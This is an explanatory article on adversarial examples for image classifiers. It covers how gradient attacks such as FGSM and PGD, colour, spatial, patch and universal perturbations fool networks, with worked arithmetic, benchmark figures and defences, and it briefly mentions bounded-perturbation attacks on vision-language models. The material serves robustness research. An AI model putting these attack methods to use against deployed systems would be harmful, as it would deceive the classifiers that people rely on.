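# Additive adversarial perturbations and the linear explanation of adversarial examples

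## What an adversarial example is and how a gradient finds one

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its correct label has not changed. In the standard case, an attacker adds small positive and negative numbers to the pixel values of a photograph, and a model that recognised the object in the original now gives the wrong answer. People often see no difference between the two pictures. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a picture of a pig that a network classifies as an airliner. The list of numbers that the attacker adds is the *perturbation*, written δ.

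Researchers have disagreed about the cause of these errors since they first found them in deep neural networks in 2013. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave an early and influential answer, the *linear explanation*, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They argued that networks respond to their inputs in a nearly linear way, so when an input has very many coordinates, tiny changes to all of them add up to a large change in the output. The argument uses a short piece of calculus that is also the basis of most attacks.

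### A classifier, its loss and its gradient

A *classifier* is a rule that assigns a label to each input. One example is a network that sorts colour photographs into ten classes, including cat, dog, ship and truck. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 32 by 32 pixel images. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives a vector x of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It returns a *class score* for each of the ten classes, and its answer is the class with the highest score.

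The *decision boundary* between cat and dog is the set of inputs for which the cat and dog scores are tied for highest. To change the network's label for a photograph from "cat" to "dog", a perturbation must move the photograph across this boundary.

The *loss*, L, is a single number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is close to zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near 1, and grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Training holds the labelled photographs fixed and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. In an attack, as Mądry and colleagues describe it, the weights stay fixed and the attacker adjusts the photograph to increase the loss.

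To do this efficiently, the attacker needs the *input gradient*, g, a vector with one entry for each of the 3,072 coordinates. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when that coordinate alone changes. If an entry is 0.5, raising the coordinate by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. Backpropagation, which computes gradients for the weights during training, computes the input gradient just as efficiently.

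### What the attacker may change

A claim that a classifier is vulnerable or safe means little without a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a proposed defence is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). In the *white-box* setting, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can therefore compute g. A *black-box* attacker cannot see inside the model and may have only the answers to a limited number of queries.

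The size of the change must also be limited. Otherwise the attacker could paste a dog over the cat, and "dog" would then be the correct label. Carlini and colleagues therefore count a misclassified input as an adversarial example when its distance from a natural input is at most some small number ε. This definition assumes that a change this small never alters the true class, which people must judge because the mathematics does not guarantee it.

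Distance needs a measure of how large δ is, and the usual measures are *norms*:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
- The ℓ0 "norm" is the number of coordinates that change at all, by whatever amount. (It is not a norm in the strict sense, since doubling δ leaves it the same.) Carlini and colleagues mention it for tasks with binary features, where a value can only flip.

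A *norm ball* of radius ε is the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most ε. It is an ordinary ball for the ℓ2 norm and a cube for the ℓ∞ norm.

The usual ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255. An 8-bit image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one step is 1/255 when the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Under this limit, each of an image's 3,072 values can move by up to 8 steps in either direction, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. The usual ℓ2 limit is 0.5. An attacker could reach it by changing every value by about 2.3 steps, or by changing one value by half its range and leaving the rest alone. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8 steps has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

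*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) took both limits from earlier papers for its public ranking of defended models. The field has kept them, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses them to compare 118 CIFAR-10 models. The *RobustBench* ranking reports *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the ball. Nobody can compute that share exactly for a large network, so Croce and colleagues run several strong attacks and report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under all of them, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network in *RobustBench* classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly and 0.00% under attack within the ℓ2 limit. The most robust model in *VanillaBench*'s ℓ∞ list reaches 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack.

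### The first-order estimate

Even with the small limits above, the ball around a photograph contains far more perturbations than anyone could try. The gradient picks out a promising one in a single calculation. For a small δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ,

where g·δ is the sum of the products g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … over all coordinates. This is the first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces the curved graph of the loss by its tangent plane at x. The attacker's problem becomes a simple one: among all δ in the ball, find the one that makes g·δ largest.

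Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can choose each coordinate of δ separately. The product gᵢδᵢ is at most ε|gᵢ|, reached when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. So the best perturbation is δ = ε·sign(g), and the estimated rise in loss is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm of g, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Goodfellow and colleagues called this single step the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

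An ℓ2 limit caps the length of δ at ε, so a larger change to one coordinate leaves less room to change the others. The product g·δ equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when δ points along g and has length ε. The attacker therefore chooses δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂, which gives an estimated rise of ε‖g‖₂.

Both results are cases of one rule. For any norm, the largest first-order rise in the loss is ε times the *dual norm* of g, defined as the largest value g·v can take when v has size at most 1. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) states this as a lemma for ℓp limits, where the rise is ε‖g‖_q with 1/p + 1/q = 1. An ℓ∞ limit therefore gives the ℓ1 norm of g, and an ℓ2 limit gives the ℓ2 norm. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial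 Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) had earlier derived the best δ for every p. When the limit is on the ℓ1 norm, the sum of all absolute changes, the best δ applies the entire change to the coordinate with the largest gradient.

An input with four coordinates is enough to see the arithmetic. Let g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, −0.4) and ε = 0.1.

| Limit on δ | Best δ | Dual norm of g | Estimated rise in loss |
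|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ at most 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.2 | 0.12 |
| ℓ2 at most 0.1 | (0.074, −0.029, 0.015, −0.059) | √0.46 ≈ 0.678 | 0.068 |
| ℓ1 at most 0.1 | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The ℓ∞ attacker gains most because its ball is larger for the same ε. The perturbation in the first row has a Euclidean length of 0.2, and if the ℓ2 attacker were allowed that length, the estimated rise would be 0.136.

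Choosing the directions at random would do much worse. There are sixteen ways to move each of the four coordinates up or down by 0.1, and their average effect on the estimate is zero because every pattern has an opposite that cancels it. Only one of the sixteen raises the estimate by 0.12. The coordinates' contributions add up in adversarial noise but tend to cancel in random noise, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues regard this difference as the hallmark of adversarial noise.

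A perturbation can raise the loss without changing the predicted class. To estimate whether it crosses the decision boundary, the attacker can run the same calculation on the difference between two class scores. Suppose the cat score exceeds the dog score by 0.1, and let g now be the gradient of the dog score minus the cat score. With the numbers in the table, the ℓ∞ attacker can raise this difference by slightly more than 0.1, which is enough to cross the boundary, while the ℓ2 attacker cannot reach 0.1. In general, the estimated distance to the boundary is the gap between the scores divided by the dual norm of the gradient, so an input that is classified confidently can still be close to the boundary if the gradient is large.

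### When the estimate is exact

If the function is linear, its graph is already a plane, and the estimate is exact for perturbations of any size. Logistic regression, which turns one linear score into a probability, comes close to this case. Its loss is curved, so ε‖g‖₁ only approximates the increase in loss, but the loss always grows as the score moves away from the correct class. The sign step is therefore the most damaging perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out.

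For other functions the tangent plane is reliable only near x. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the sign step and the normalised gradient step fall short of the true worst case by an error of order ε², so halving ε cuts the error to roughly a quarter once ε is small. The result does not specify how small ε must be. Suppose the loss in the four-coordinate example bends downwards equally in all directions, which subtracts (c/2)‖δ‖₂² from the estimate. For the ℓ∞ step, ‖δ‖₂² is 0.04. With c = 1, the rise shrinks from 0.12 to 0.10. With c = 10, the same step *lowers* the loss by 0.08, making the network more confident in the correct answer. If the loss may bend this way, an attacker can take many short steps and recompute the gradient at each one, as in projected gradient descent (PGD).

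### The discovery in 2013

People were deliberately fooling classifiers well before anyone applied this calculus to neural networks. Spammers disguised words that filters looked for and added words typical of legitimate mail. Researchers had studied such evasion for linear classifiers and a few related kinds. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) extended this work to any classifier whose score has a gradient. The attacker alters a malicious sample after training, without changing the training data. Each step moves the sample down the gradient of the "malicious" score, and if the sample ends up beyond a maximum distance from the original, the algorithm moves it back to that limit.

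Their main test was a detector of malicious PDF files that counted how often certain keywords occurred in each file. Removing content could break the file, so the attacker could only add keywords. Adding between 5 and 10 was enough to get malicious files past a linear support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary) almost every time. An attacker who could not see the detector and instead trained a substitute on only 100 samples did nearly as well.

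The neural networks in the same experiment at first looked much safer because their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary. The gradient there was close to zero, so the search stopped soon after it began. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the sample towards typical legitimate files, the search made progress and many more attacks succeeded. An attack that fails because the gradient is close to zero is therefore poor evidence that no adversarial example exists.

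Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) brought the problem to deep image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and coined the term "adversarial examples". Biggio and colleagues had fixed a maximum distance and pushed the score as far as it would go. Szegedy and colleagues instead fixed a wrong label and looked for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that produced it, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They solved this approximately with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method that also uses gradients, and it worked on every image they tried. AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich", although the alterations were hard to see.

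Adversarial perturbations reduce accuracy far more than random noise does, even when the noise is much larger. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of several models to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, yet a model still classified 51% of them correctly. Models without hidden layers are vulnerable too. A linear classifier failed at an average distortion of 0.062, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for the two networks with hidden layers.

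Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples *transfer*, meaning that they can fool models they were not made for. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training data and made adversarial examples for the first. Only 5.9% of these fooled the second network. When they enlarged the perturbations to a size of 0.1, the share rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. So the errors could not be just an accident of one network's training. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples occupy rare pockets of the input space, but they could not explain why different networks would share them. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the linear explanation, which they presented as the first to account for this.

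## What makes a perturbation additive

The word "additive" describes the set of altered images from which an attacker may choose. It cannot describe a single altered image, because any altered image x′ equals the original x plus a perturbation x′ − x, even if the attacker made it by rotating the photograph, tinting it or sticking a label on it.

Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, write a threat model as a function t that takes an image and returns every image the attacker may put in its place. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, use this notation to define the additive threat model:

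t(x) = {(x₁ + δ₁, …, xₙ + δₙ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}.

The norm ball of allowed perturbations is the same for every input, except that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Within the ball, the attacker can change the coordinates in any pattern, although an ℓ2 bound limits the combined size of the changes. FGSM depends on this freedom because the signs of the gradient can form any pattern.

An attacker who recolours or moves pixels has less freedom in some respects and more in others. A row of four grey pixels with the values (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8) is enough to see this:

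| Attack | Altered row | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, ℓ∞ limit 0.03 | (0.23, 0.17, 0.83, 0.77) | (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, −0.03) |
| Recolouring: multiply every value by 0.9 | (0.18, 0.18, 0.72, 0.72) | (−0.02, −0.02, −0.08, −0.08) |
| Moving: shift the row one place to the right | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8) | (0, 0, −0.6, 0) |

The recolouring attacker must give identical pixels the same new colour, so it cannot produce the alternating pattern in the first row. The shift changes one pixel by twenty times the additive limit and leaves the other three unchanged. On a row of four identical pixels, the same shift would change nothing. The differences that a shift can produce therefore depend on the picture, while the norm ball is the same for every picture.

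### Colour attacks

Laidlaw and Feizi call an attack *functional* if it applies a single function f to every feature of the input:

(x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

In a colour image, each feature is the whole colour of one pixel. The attacker might use f to turn every red pixel light red. Shading and the outlines of objects survive such a change, so f can alter colours more without people noticing than separate changes to each pixel could.

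On its own, this definition restricts the attacker less than it appears to. If no two pixels in a photograph have exactly the same colour, f can change each pixel independently. With a limit of ε on the change to each colour value, the attacker can then produce any image in the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore suggest a second condition, that f must change similar colours in similar ways, so that if it lightens green pixels, it must also lighten yellow-green ones.

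Their attack, ReColorAdv, works on a grid of reference colours. The attacker chooses a new colour for each grid point and interpolates between the nearest points to recolour everything else. A penalty discourages neighbouring grid points from moving in different ways, and PGD adjusts the grid until the classifier errs. In the red-green-blue representation, each value can change by up to 0.1, or about 25 steps out of 255, compared with the usual additive limit of 8 steps. Laidlaw and Feizi also ran the attack in CIELUV, a colour space in which distances roughly match how different two colours look to people. The CIELUV grid has 16 × 32 × 32 points with three values each, which makes 49,152 adjustable numbers for an image with only 3,072. With so many parameters, the attack relies on the limits on f to keep the result looking natural.

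On CIFAR-10, ReColorAdv cut the accuracy of an undefended network from 92.2% to 3.0% in the CIELUV colour space and to 5.9% in RGB. Converting every image to greyscale before classification did not help. The greyscale network classified 88.3% of unaltered images correctly and 4.1% under the CIELUV attack, which can still change brightness.

### Spatial attacks

A spatial attack moves pixels and leaves their colours alone, except where it has to blend neighbouring values. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, studied one of the simplest versions. The attacker rotates the image by an angle θ about its centre and then slides it a pixels sideways and b pixels vertically, so a pixel at position (u, v) moves to

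u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + a,
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + b.

The attacker chooses only three numbers: the rotation angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10. They tried 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 combinations on each image and counted the attack as successful if any of them caused a misclassification. Accuracy fell from 92.62% to 2.80% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.96% to 31.42% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. When they surrounded the CIFAR-10 images with a black border so that no part of the picture was cut off, accuracy under attack was still only 6.55%, so lost corners do not explain the result.

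Gradients were of little use in finding the worst rotation and shift. Engstrom and colleagues also tried 200 steps of PGD on the three numbers that define the transformation, and the CIFAR-10 network still classified 62.69% of images correctly. A single random transformation was about as effective, leaving accuracy at 60.93%, and the worst of ten random ones lowered it to 20.13%. The loss rises and falls repeatedly as the angle changes, so gradient search gets stuck on low peaks. A linear approximation of the loss works well for an attacker inside a small norm ball, but it predicts the loss poorly over a range of 60 degrees.

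*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gave the attacker far more control. In its attack, stAdv, each pixel of the new image takes its value from a slightly displaced position in the original. Together, the displacements form a *flow field*, with two numbers per pixel, or 2,048 for a CIFAR-10 image. A displaced position usually falls between pixels, so the attack takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones. For example, if the position is a quarter of the way from a pixel of value 0.2 to a neighbour of value 0.8, the new value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. This average changes smoothly with the displacement, so the attacker can use gradients.

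The attack minimises the sum of two terms. The first falls as the score of the attacker's chosen wrong class overtakes the others, and the second penalises differences in how adjacent pixels move. This penalty ranks changes to an image quite differently from the ℓ2 norm. For example, sliding the whole image moves all the pixels together, so the penalty is zero, but the ℓ2 difference may be very large.

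stAdv made two undefended CIFAR-10 networks output the chosen wrong label in 99.56% and 98.84% of cases. Xiao and colleagues also showed pairs of images, an original and its altered version, to 93 people for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The participants picked the altered image in 47.01% of trials, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart.

### Borderline cases

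Rotating a 32 by 32 image by about 3.6 degrees moves the pixels at the middle of each side by one place. If a black object meets a white background there, some values can change by the full range from 0 to 1, though a person sees only a slight tilt. An ℓ∞ ball needs ε = 1 to include that change, and a ball of that size contains every possible image. Engstrom and colleagues point out that pictures can look alike without being close in any norm, even though a small norm does imply that they look alike.

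Suppose an attacker can change an image's brightness only by adding the same number c, of size at most 8/255, to every pixel. This attack is not additive in the sense used here, because the coordinates cannot move separately, even though it adds a vector and every resulting image lies in the usual ℓ∞ ball. To first order, the loss rises by c times the sum of the gradient's entries, so positive and negative entries cancel. In the earlier four-coordinate example, g was (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, −0.4). Those entries sum to zero, so a uniform shift does not raise the loss, whereas the sign step with ε = 0.1 raised it by 0.12.

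In an **adversarial patch** attack, the attacker overwrites a small region of the image with any values and leaves the rest unchanged. *STROKE* (2026), which describes an attack by occlusion, limits the share of the image covered, nominally to 2%. On a CIFAR-10 image that would be about 20 pixels, or 60 values. If all of them changed by the full range, the perturbation would have a Euclidean length of 7.7, against the usual limit of 0.5. At a fixed position, a patch amounts to an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 1 on those 60 coordinates. But the changed pixels must lie together, whereas an ℓ0 limit of 20 pixels would let the attacker scatter them anywhere. Patches are closely related to additive attacks but fall outside the definition because the allowed set is not a norm ball.

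**One perturbation for every image.** An attacker may have to choose a single perturbation in advance and use it on all inputs. Such a perturbation is called *universal*, and it need not be additive. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, compute each altered image as

x′ = F(x) + δ,

where F moves pixels according to one flow field and δ is one noise pattern, with both the same for all images. If F leaves every pixel in place, the attack is additive. If δ is zero, it is purely spatial, and the difference x′ − x varies from image to image even though the attacker uses the same flow field throughout. The combined attack fooled networks on up to 90.9% of CIFAR-10 images and 99.24% of ImageNet images.

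Text consists of discrete units, so a small perturbation can't be added to a word directly. A computer may store a word as number 1,204 in a vocabulary, but adding 3 gives an unrelated word, and adding 0.01 gives no word. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest replacing a word with a synonym throughout a document, which is a functional attack because it changes every occurrence in the same way. Addition becomes possible once a network has turned each word into an *embedding*, a vector of real numbers. An attacker with access to those vectors can add a small δ to them, but the result will rarely be the embedding of any word, so an attacker who can submit only text usually can't produce it. An attacker can also add to counts, such as the keyword counts in Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiment, but only in whole numbers.

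### Combining additive and spatial changes

If people overlook both faint noise and slight distortion, they may well overlook the two together. An attacker who uses both can produce images that neither method could produce alone. Laidlaw and Feizi prove this for noise and brightness. Suppose the attacker can add up to 8/255 to each pixel, or subtract as much, and can scale the brightness of the whole image by up to 10%. The attacker darkens a greyscale image by 10% and then adds 8/255 to one pixel. If any other pixel was brighter than about 0.31, it has changed by more than 8/255, so noise alone could not have produced the image. Scaling alone could not have produced it either, because every other pixel is at 0.9 times its original value and the brightened pixel is not.

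Jordan and colleagues prove a similar result for noise and flow fields, with a condition on the contrast in the image. Let ε be the largest change that the noise can make to a pixel, and let r be the largest horizontal or vertical displacement in the flow field, which can be at most one pixel. The image needs two kinds of place:

- a low-contrast pixel, which differs from all eight of its neighbours by less than ε/(2r);
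- a high-contrast pixel, which differs from a neighbour directly beside, above or below it by more than ε/r.

If ε = 8 steps and r = half a pixel, the low-contrast pixel differs from its neighbours by less than 8 steps, so moving it half a pixel both horizontally and vertically changes it by less than 2 × ½ × 8 = 8 steps. Noise can change it by the full 8 steps, which the flow field cannot match. The high-contrast pixel differs from one neighbour by more than 16 steps, so moving it halfway there changes it by more than 8, which noise cannot match. Neither method alone can therefore produce an image that combines this noise at the low-contrast pixel with this movement at the high-contrast one. The condition is easy to meet because flat backgrounds have low contrast and the edges of objects have high contrast. Jordan and colleagues checked 384 random CIFAR-10 images and found both kinds of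 pixel in every one.

The theorem establishes that the extra images exist, and leaves open whether they fool classifiers. In an experiment, a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks classified 38.14% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under ℓ∞ noise, 14.02% under a flow attack and 5.42% under both. Some of this drop was inevitable, because an attacker with more options can always ignore the new ones. (The experiment also allowed displacements of 1.6 pixels, beyond the range that the proof covers.)

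Comparing attacks at equal visibility is more informative. Jordan and colleagues measured visibility with LPIPS, which compares how strongly two images activate the units of a neural network and agrees fairly well with human judgements. A network trained on the combined attack had an accuracy of 36.09% against noise of up to 8 steps alone. When they also allowed displacements of up to 0.4 pixels, accuracy fell to 22.81%. The attack also became less visible by this measure, with the average LPIPS distance falling from 2.83 to 2.63 in their units.

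### Do defences against additive attacks stop the others?

Adversarial training, the standard defence against additive attacks, trains a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Laidlaw and Feizi trained CIFAR-10 networks against each type of attack and tested each network against every type. The table gives the percentage of images that each network classified correctly. The colour attack used the CIELUV colour space, and the additive attack had an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

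| Training | No attack | Colour | Additive | Flow | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Against colour | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Against additive | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 2.2 |
| Against flow | 82.7 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| Against all three combined | 88.9 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 26.6 | 5.7 |

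TRADES, a more refined form of training against additive attacks, was used here on a larger network and gave the best result against every attack. Training against additive attacks helped considerably against recolouring and somewhat against flow fields, while training against recolouring or flow fields gave almost no protection against additive noise. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that colour and additive attacks have more in common because both change pixels in place.

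Engstrom and colleagues found that training against ℓ∞ perturbations gave little or no protection against rotations and shifts. It raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the worst rotation and shift only from 2.80% to 6.02%, and it lowered accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST from 26.02% to 1.20%.

More recent work confirms that protection against one type of attack carries over poorly to others, and that colour attacks can be much more damaging than the results in the table. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) tested defences intended to cover several attack types on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using a strong variant of PGD and a colour attack called ACE. One existing method, RAMP, kept 25.5% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, as much as a network trained on that attack alone, but only 2.9% under ACE. Another, MNG, kept 30.3% under ACE and 4.7% under the ℓ∞ attack. The accuracies under ACE may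 be lower than the 50.6% in the table partly because the data is harder and partly because ACE makes broad shifts across the image, while ReColorAdv limits how far each colour can move.

Xie and colleagues use the first-order calculation to explain the conflict. A small colour transformation can move an image only within a subspace that depends on the image. If the model's input gradient is perpendicular to that subspace, its output doesn't change to first order. Resistance to additive noise requires the whole gradient to be small, but the gradient can't be zero because the output has to vary with whatever distinguishes the classes.

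In a two-dimensional example, the classes differ along u = (1, 1), and the model's gradient g must satisfy g·u ≥ 1. The shortest such gradient is (0.5, 0.5), with a length of 0.71. If recolouring moves the image along (1, 0), a model that ignores colour must have a gradient whose first entry is zero. The shortest gradient is then (0, 1), with a length of 1, so ignoring colour makes the model 41% more sensitive to ℓ2 noise. Xie and colleagues' analysis covers ℓp norms with p strictly between 1 and infinity, so it supports their ℓ∞ experiment only by analogy. It also does not predict how large the effect will be in a trained network.

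Their own defence first guesses the type of attack and then sends the image through filters specialised for that type. It reached 37.4% under ACE and 13.6% under the ℓ∞ attack, a better balance, but it still gave up nearly half of the additive robustness that ordinary adversarial training provides.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, considered a defender who learns of new attacks one at a time. Training the model further on a new attack made it less resistant to earlier ones. They proved that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is bounded by how far each attack can move the class scores, plus a term for sampling error. They therefore penalised changes in these scores during both the original training and the later updates. The penalty raised accuracy under the worst of three attacks (ℓ2,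 flow and colour) by 5.48%.

Another approach is to clean the image before classifying it, often with a generative model trained on ordinary images. In tests in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025), this protected better against unfamiliar types of attack than two forms of adversarial training, which worked only against the attacks used in training. But adversarially trained models were more consistent when the attacker kept the same ℓ∞ limit and changed only the method of searching within it.

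## Why most attacks add a bounded perturbation

No published count seems to cover the whole literature, so the claim that most attacks are additive rests on partial surveys, benchmarks and researchers' descriptions of their field. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) come closest to a count in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found well over fifty papers on defences in which the attacker receives an input drawn from the data and may add any perturbation whose ℓp norm (the family that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞) is at most ε. In 2019, Laidlaw and Feizi called the additive threat model the most common one, and their examples include attacks that never compute a gradient.

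Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, gathered 83 papers on attacks against image classifiers from 2022 onwards. Of the 15 attack variants they tabulated for closer comparison, 11 had an ℓ∞ limit, three an ℓ0 limit and one an ℓ2 limit. This tally probably overstates how common norm limits are, because they selected attacks whose changes people should not notice. They also reported a recent shift towards unrestricted attacks, which need not stay close to an original image.

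The benchmarks are more uniform. In 2026 Bunzel found 186 defended models in the four *RobustBench* rankings that involve an attacker. Three of those rankings use an ℓ∞ limit and contain 166 of the models, and the fourth uses an ℓ2 limit. *RobustBench* also ranks models on natural corruptions, but Croce and colleagues explain that this score is an average and no attacker picks the worst case.

Researchers also use bounded additive perturbations against vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) uses the familiar ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and *PDA* (2026) tests a defence at limits from 2/255 to 8/255. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) attacks Gemma-3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 with limits of only 0.002 to 0.005, or about half a step to just over one step of an 8-bit colour value if pixels run from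 0 to 1. For models that also choose physical actions, *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) calls ℓ∞-bounded PGD "the field-standard threat model". One exception is the attack in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026), which learns a patch that works on any input.

All of this evidence concerns images. Text has no small additive changes. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that the features of network traffic are highly correlated and constrained, so an intruder can't adjust each one freely. The claim that most attacks are additive therefore applies to continuous inputs whose coordinates an attacker can change separately.

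### Gradient steps that stay inside the ball

Attacks often add a perturbation partly because this makes the gradient easy to compute. If the altered input is x + δ, a small change to δ changes the input by the same amount, so the gradient of the loss with respect to δ equals the input gradient at x + δ, which backpropagation computes directly. An attacker who rotates the image must also work out how every pixel changes with the angle.

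That convenience doesn't explain much on its own because, as Jordan and colleagues note, an attacker can use gradients with any differentiable transformation, and attacks with flow fields do so. The norm ball's limit is also very easy to enforce. In their recolouring attack, Laidlaw and Feizi could cap the change to each colour by clipping, but they needed a penalty to keep similar colours together because that rule was difficult to enforce directly.

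Projected gradient descent (PGD) relies on both advantages. Under an ℓ∞ limit it works as follows:

1. Start at δ = 0 or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the input gradient at x + δ.
3. Move every coordinate of δ by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project δ onto the ball, which means replacing it with the nearest allowed perturbation. For the ℓ∞ norm, this sets any entry above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε.
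5. Clip the pixel values of x + δ to the range from 0 to 1, and return to the second step.

For example, suppose a perturbation has two coordinates and raises the loss by δ₁ + 2δ₂ − 20δ₂². Let ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04. The gradient's first entry is always 1, and its second is 2 − 40δ₂, which is negative when δ₂ exceeds 0.05.

| Step | Gradient | δ after the move | δ after projection | Rise in loss |
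|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (0.04, 0.04) | (0.04, 0.04) | 0.088 |
| 2 | (1, 0.4) | (0.08, 0.08) | (0.08, 0.08) | 0.112 |
| 3 | (1, −1.2) | (0.12, 0.04) | (0.10, 0.04) | 0.148 |

The third step moves δ₁ to 0.12, outside the ball, and the projection returns it to 0.10 and leaves δ₂ unchanged. The loss can rise by at most 0.15, at (0.10, 0.05), so three steps come close to the maximum. A single sign step of size 0.10 would have reached (0.10, 0.10) and raised the loss by only 0.10. If the first pixel had started at 0.95, the last clip would also have lowered its new value from 1.05 to 1, leaving δ₁ = 0.05.

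For an ℓ2 limit, the projection shrinks the whole vector instead. The vector (0.12, 0.04) has length 0.126, so with a limit of 0.10 the projection would scale it to about (0.095, 0.032).

A fourth ℓ∞ step in the example would move δ₂ back to 0.08 and reduce the rise to 0.132. With a fixed α, the search would keep alternating between those two points, so the step size affects the attack's strength. The starting point also matters, because a search that follows the gradient can stop at a lower local maximum. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, use 50 steps of size ε/4 and five restarts. *Grounding-Driven Attack* uses 100 steps of size 1/255 within a ball of radius 8/255.

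### Searching for the smallest perturbation

PGD fixes the size of the perturbation and looks for the highest loss. The older L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues worked the other way round. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) sets the two formulations side by side:

maximise L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε;

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the model misclassifying x + δ.

The difficulty with minimising ‖δ‖ is that "the model misclassifies x + δ" is either true or false, so it has no slope for a gradient method to follow. Carlini and Wagner's attack of 2017, which *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes, replaces the condition with a term based on the margin between the class scores. In a simple ℓ2 version, the attacker minimises

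‖δ‖₂² + c · max(lead of the correct class, 0),

where the weight c sets how much the lead matters compared with the size of the perturbation.

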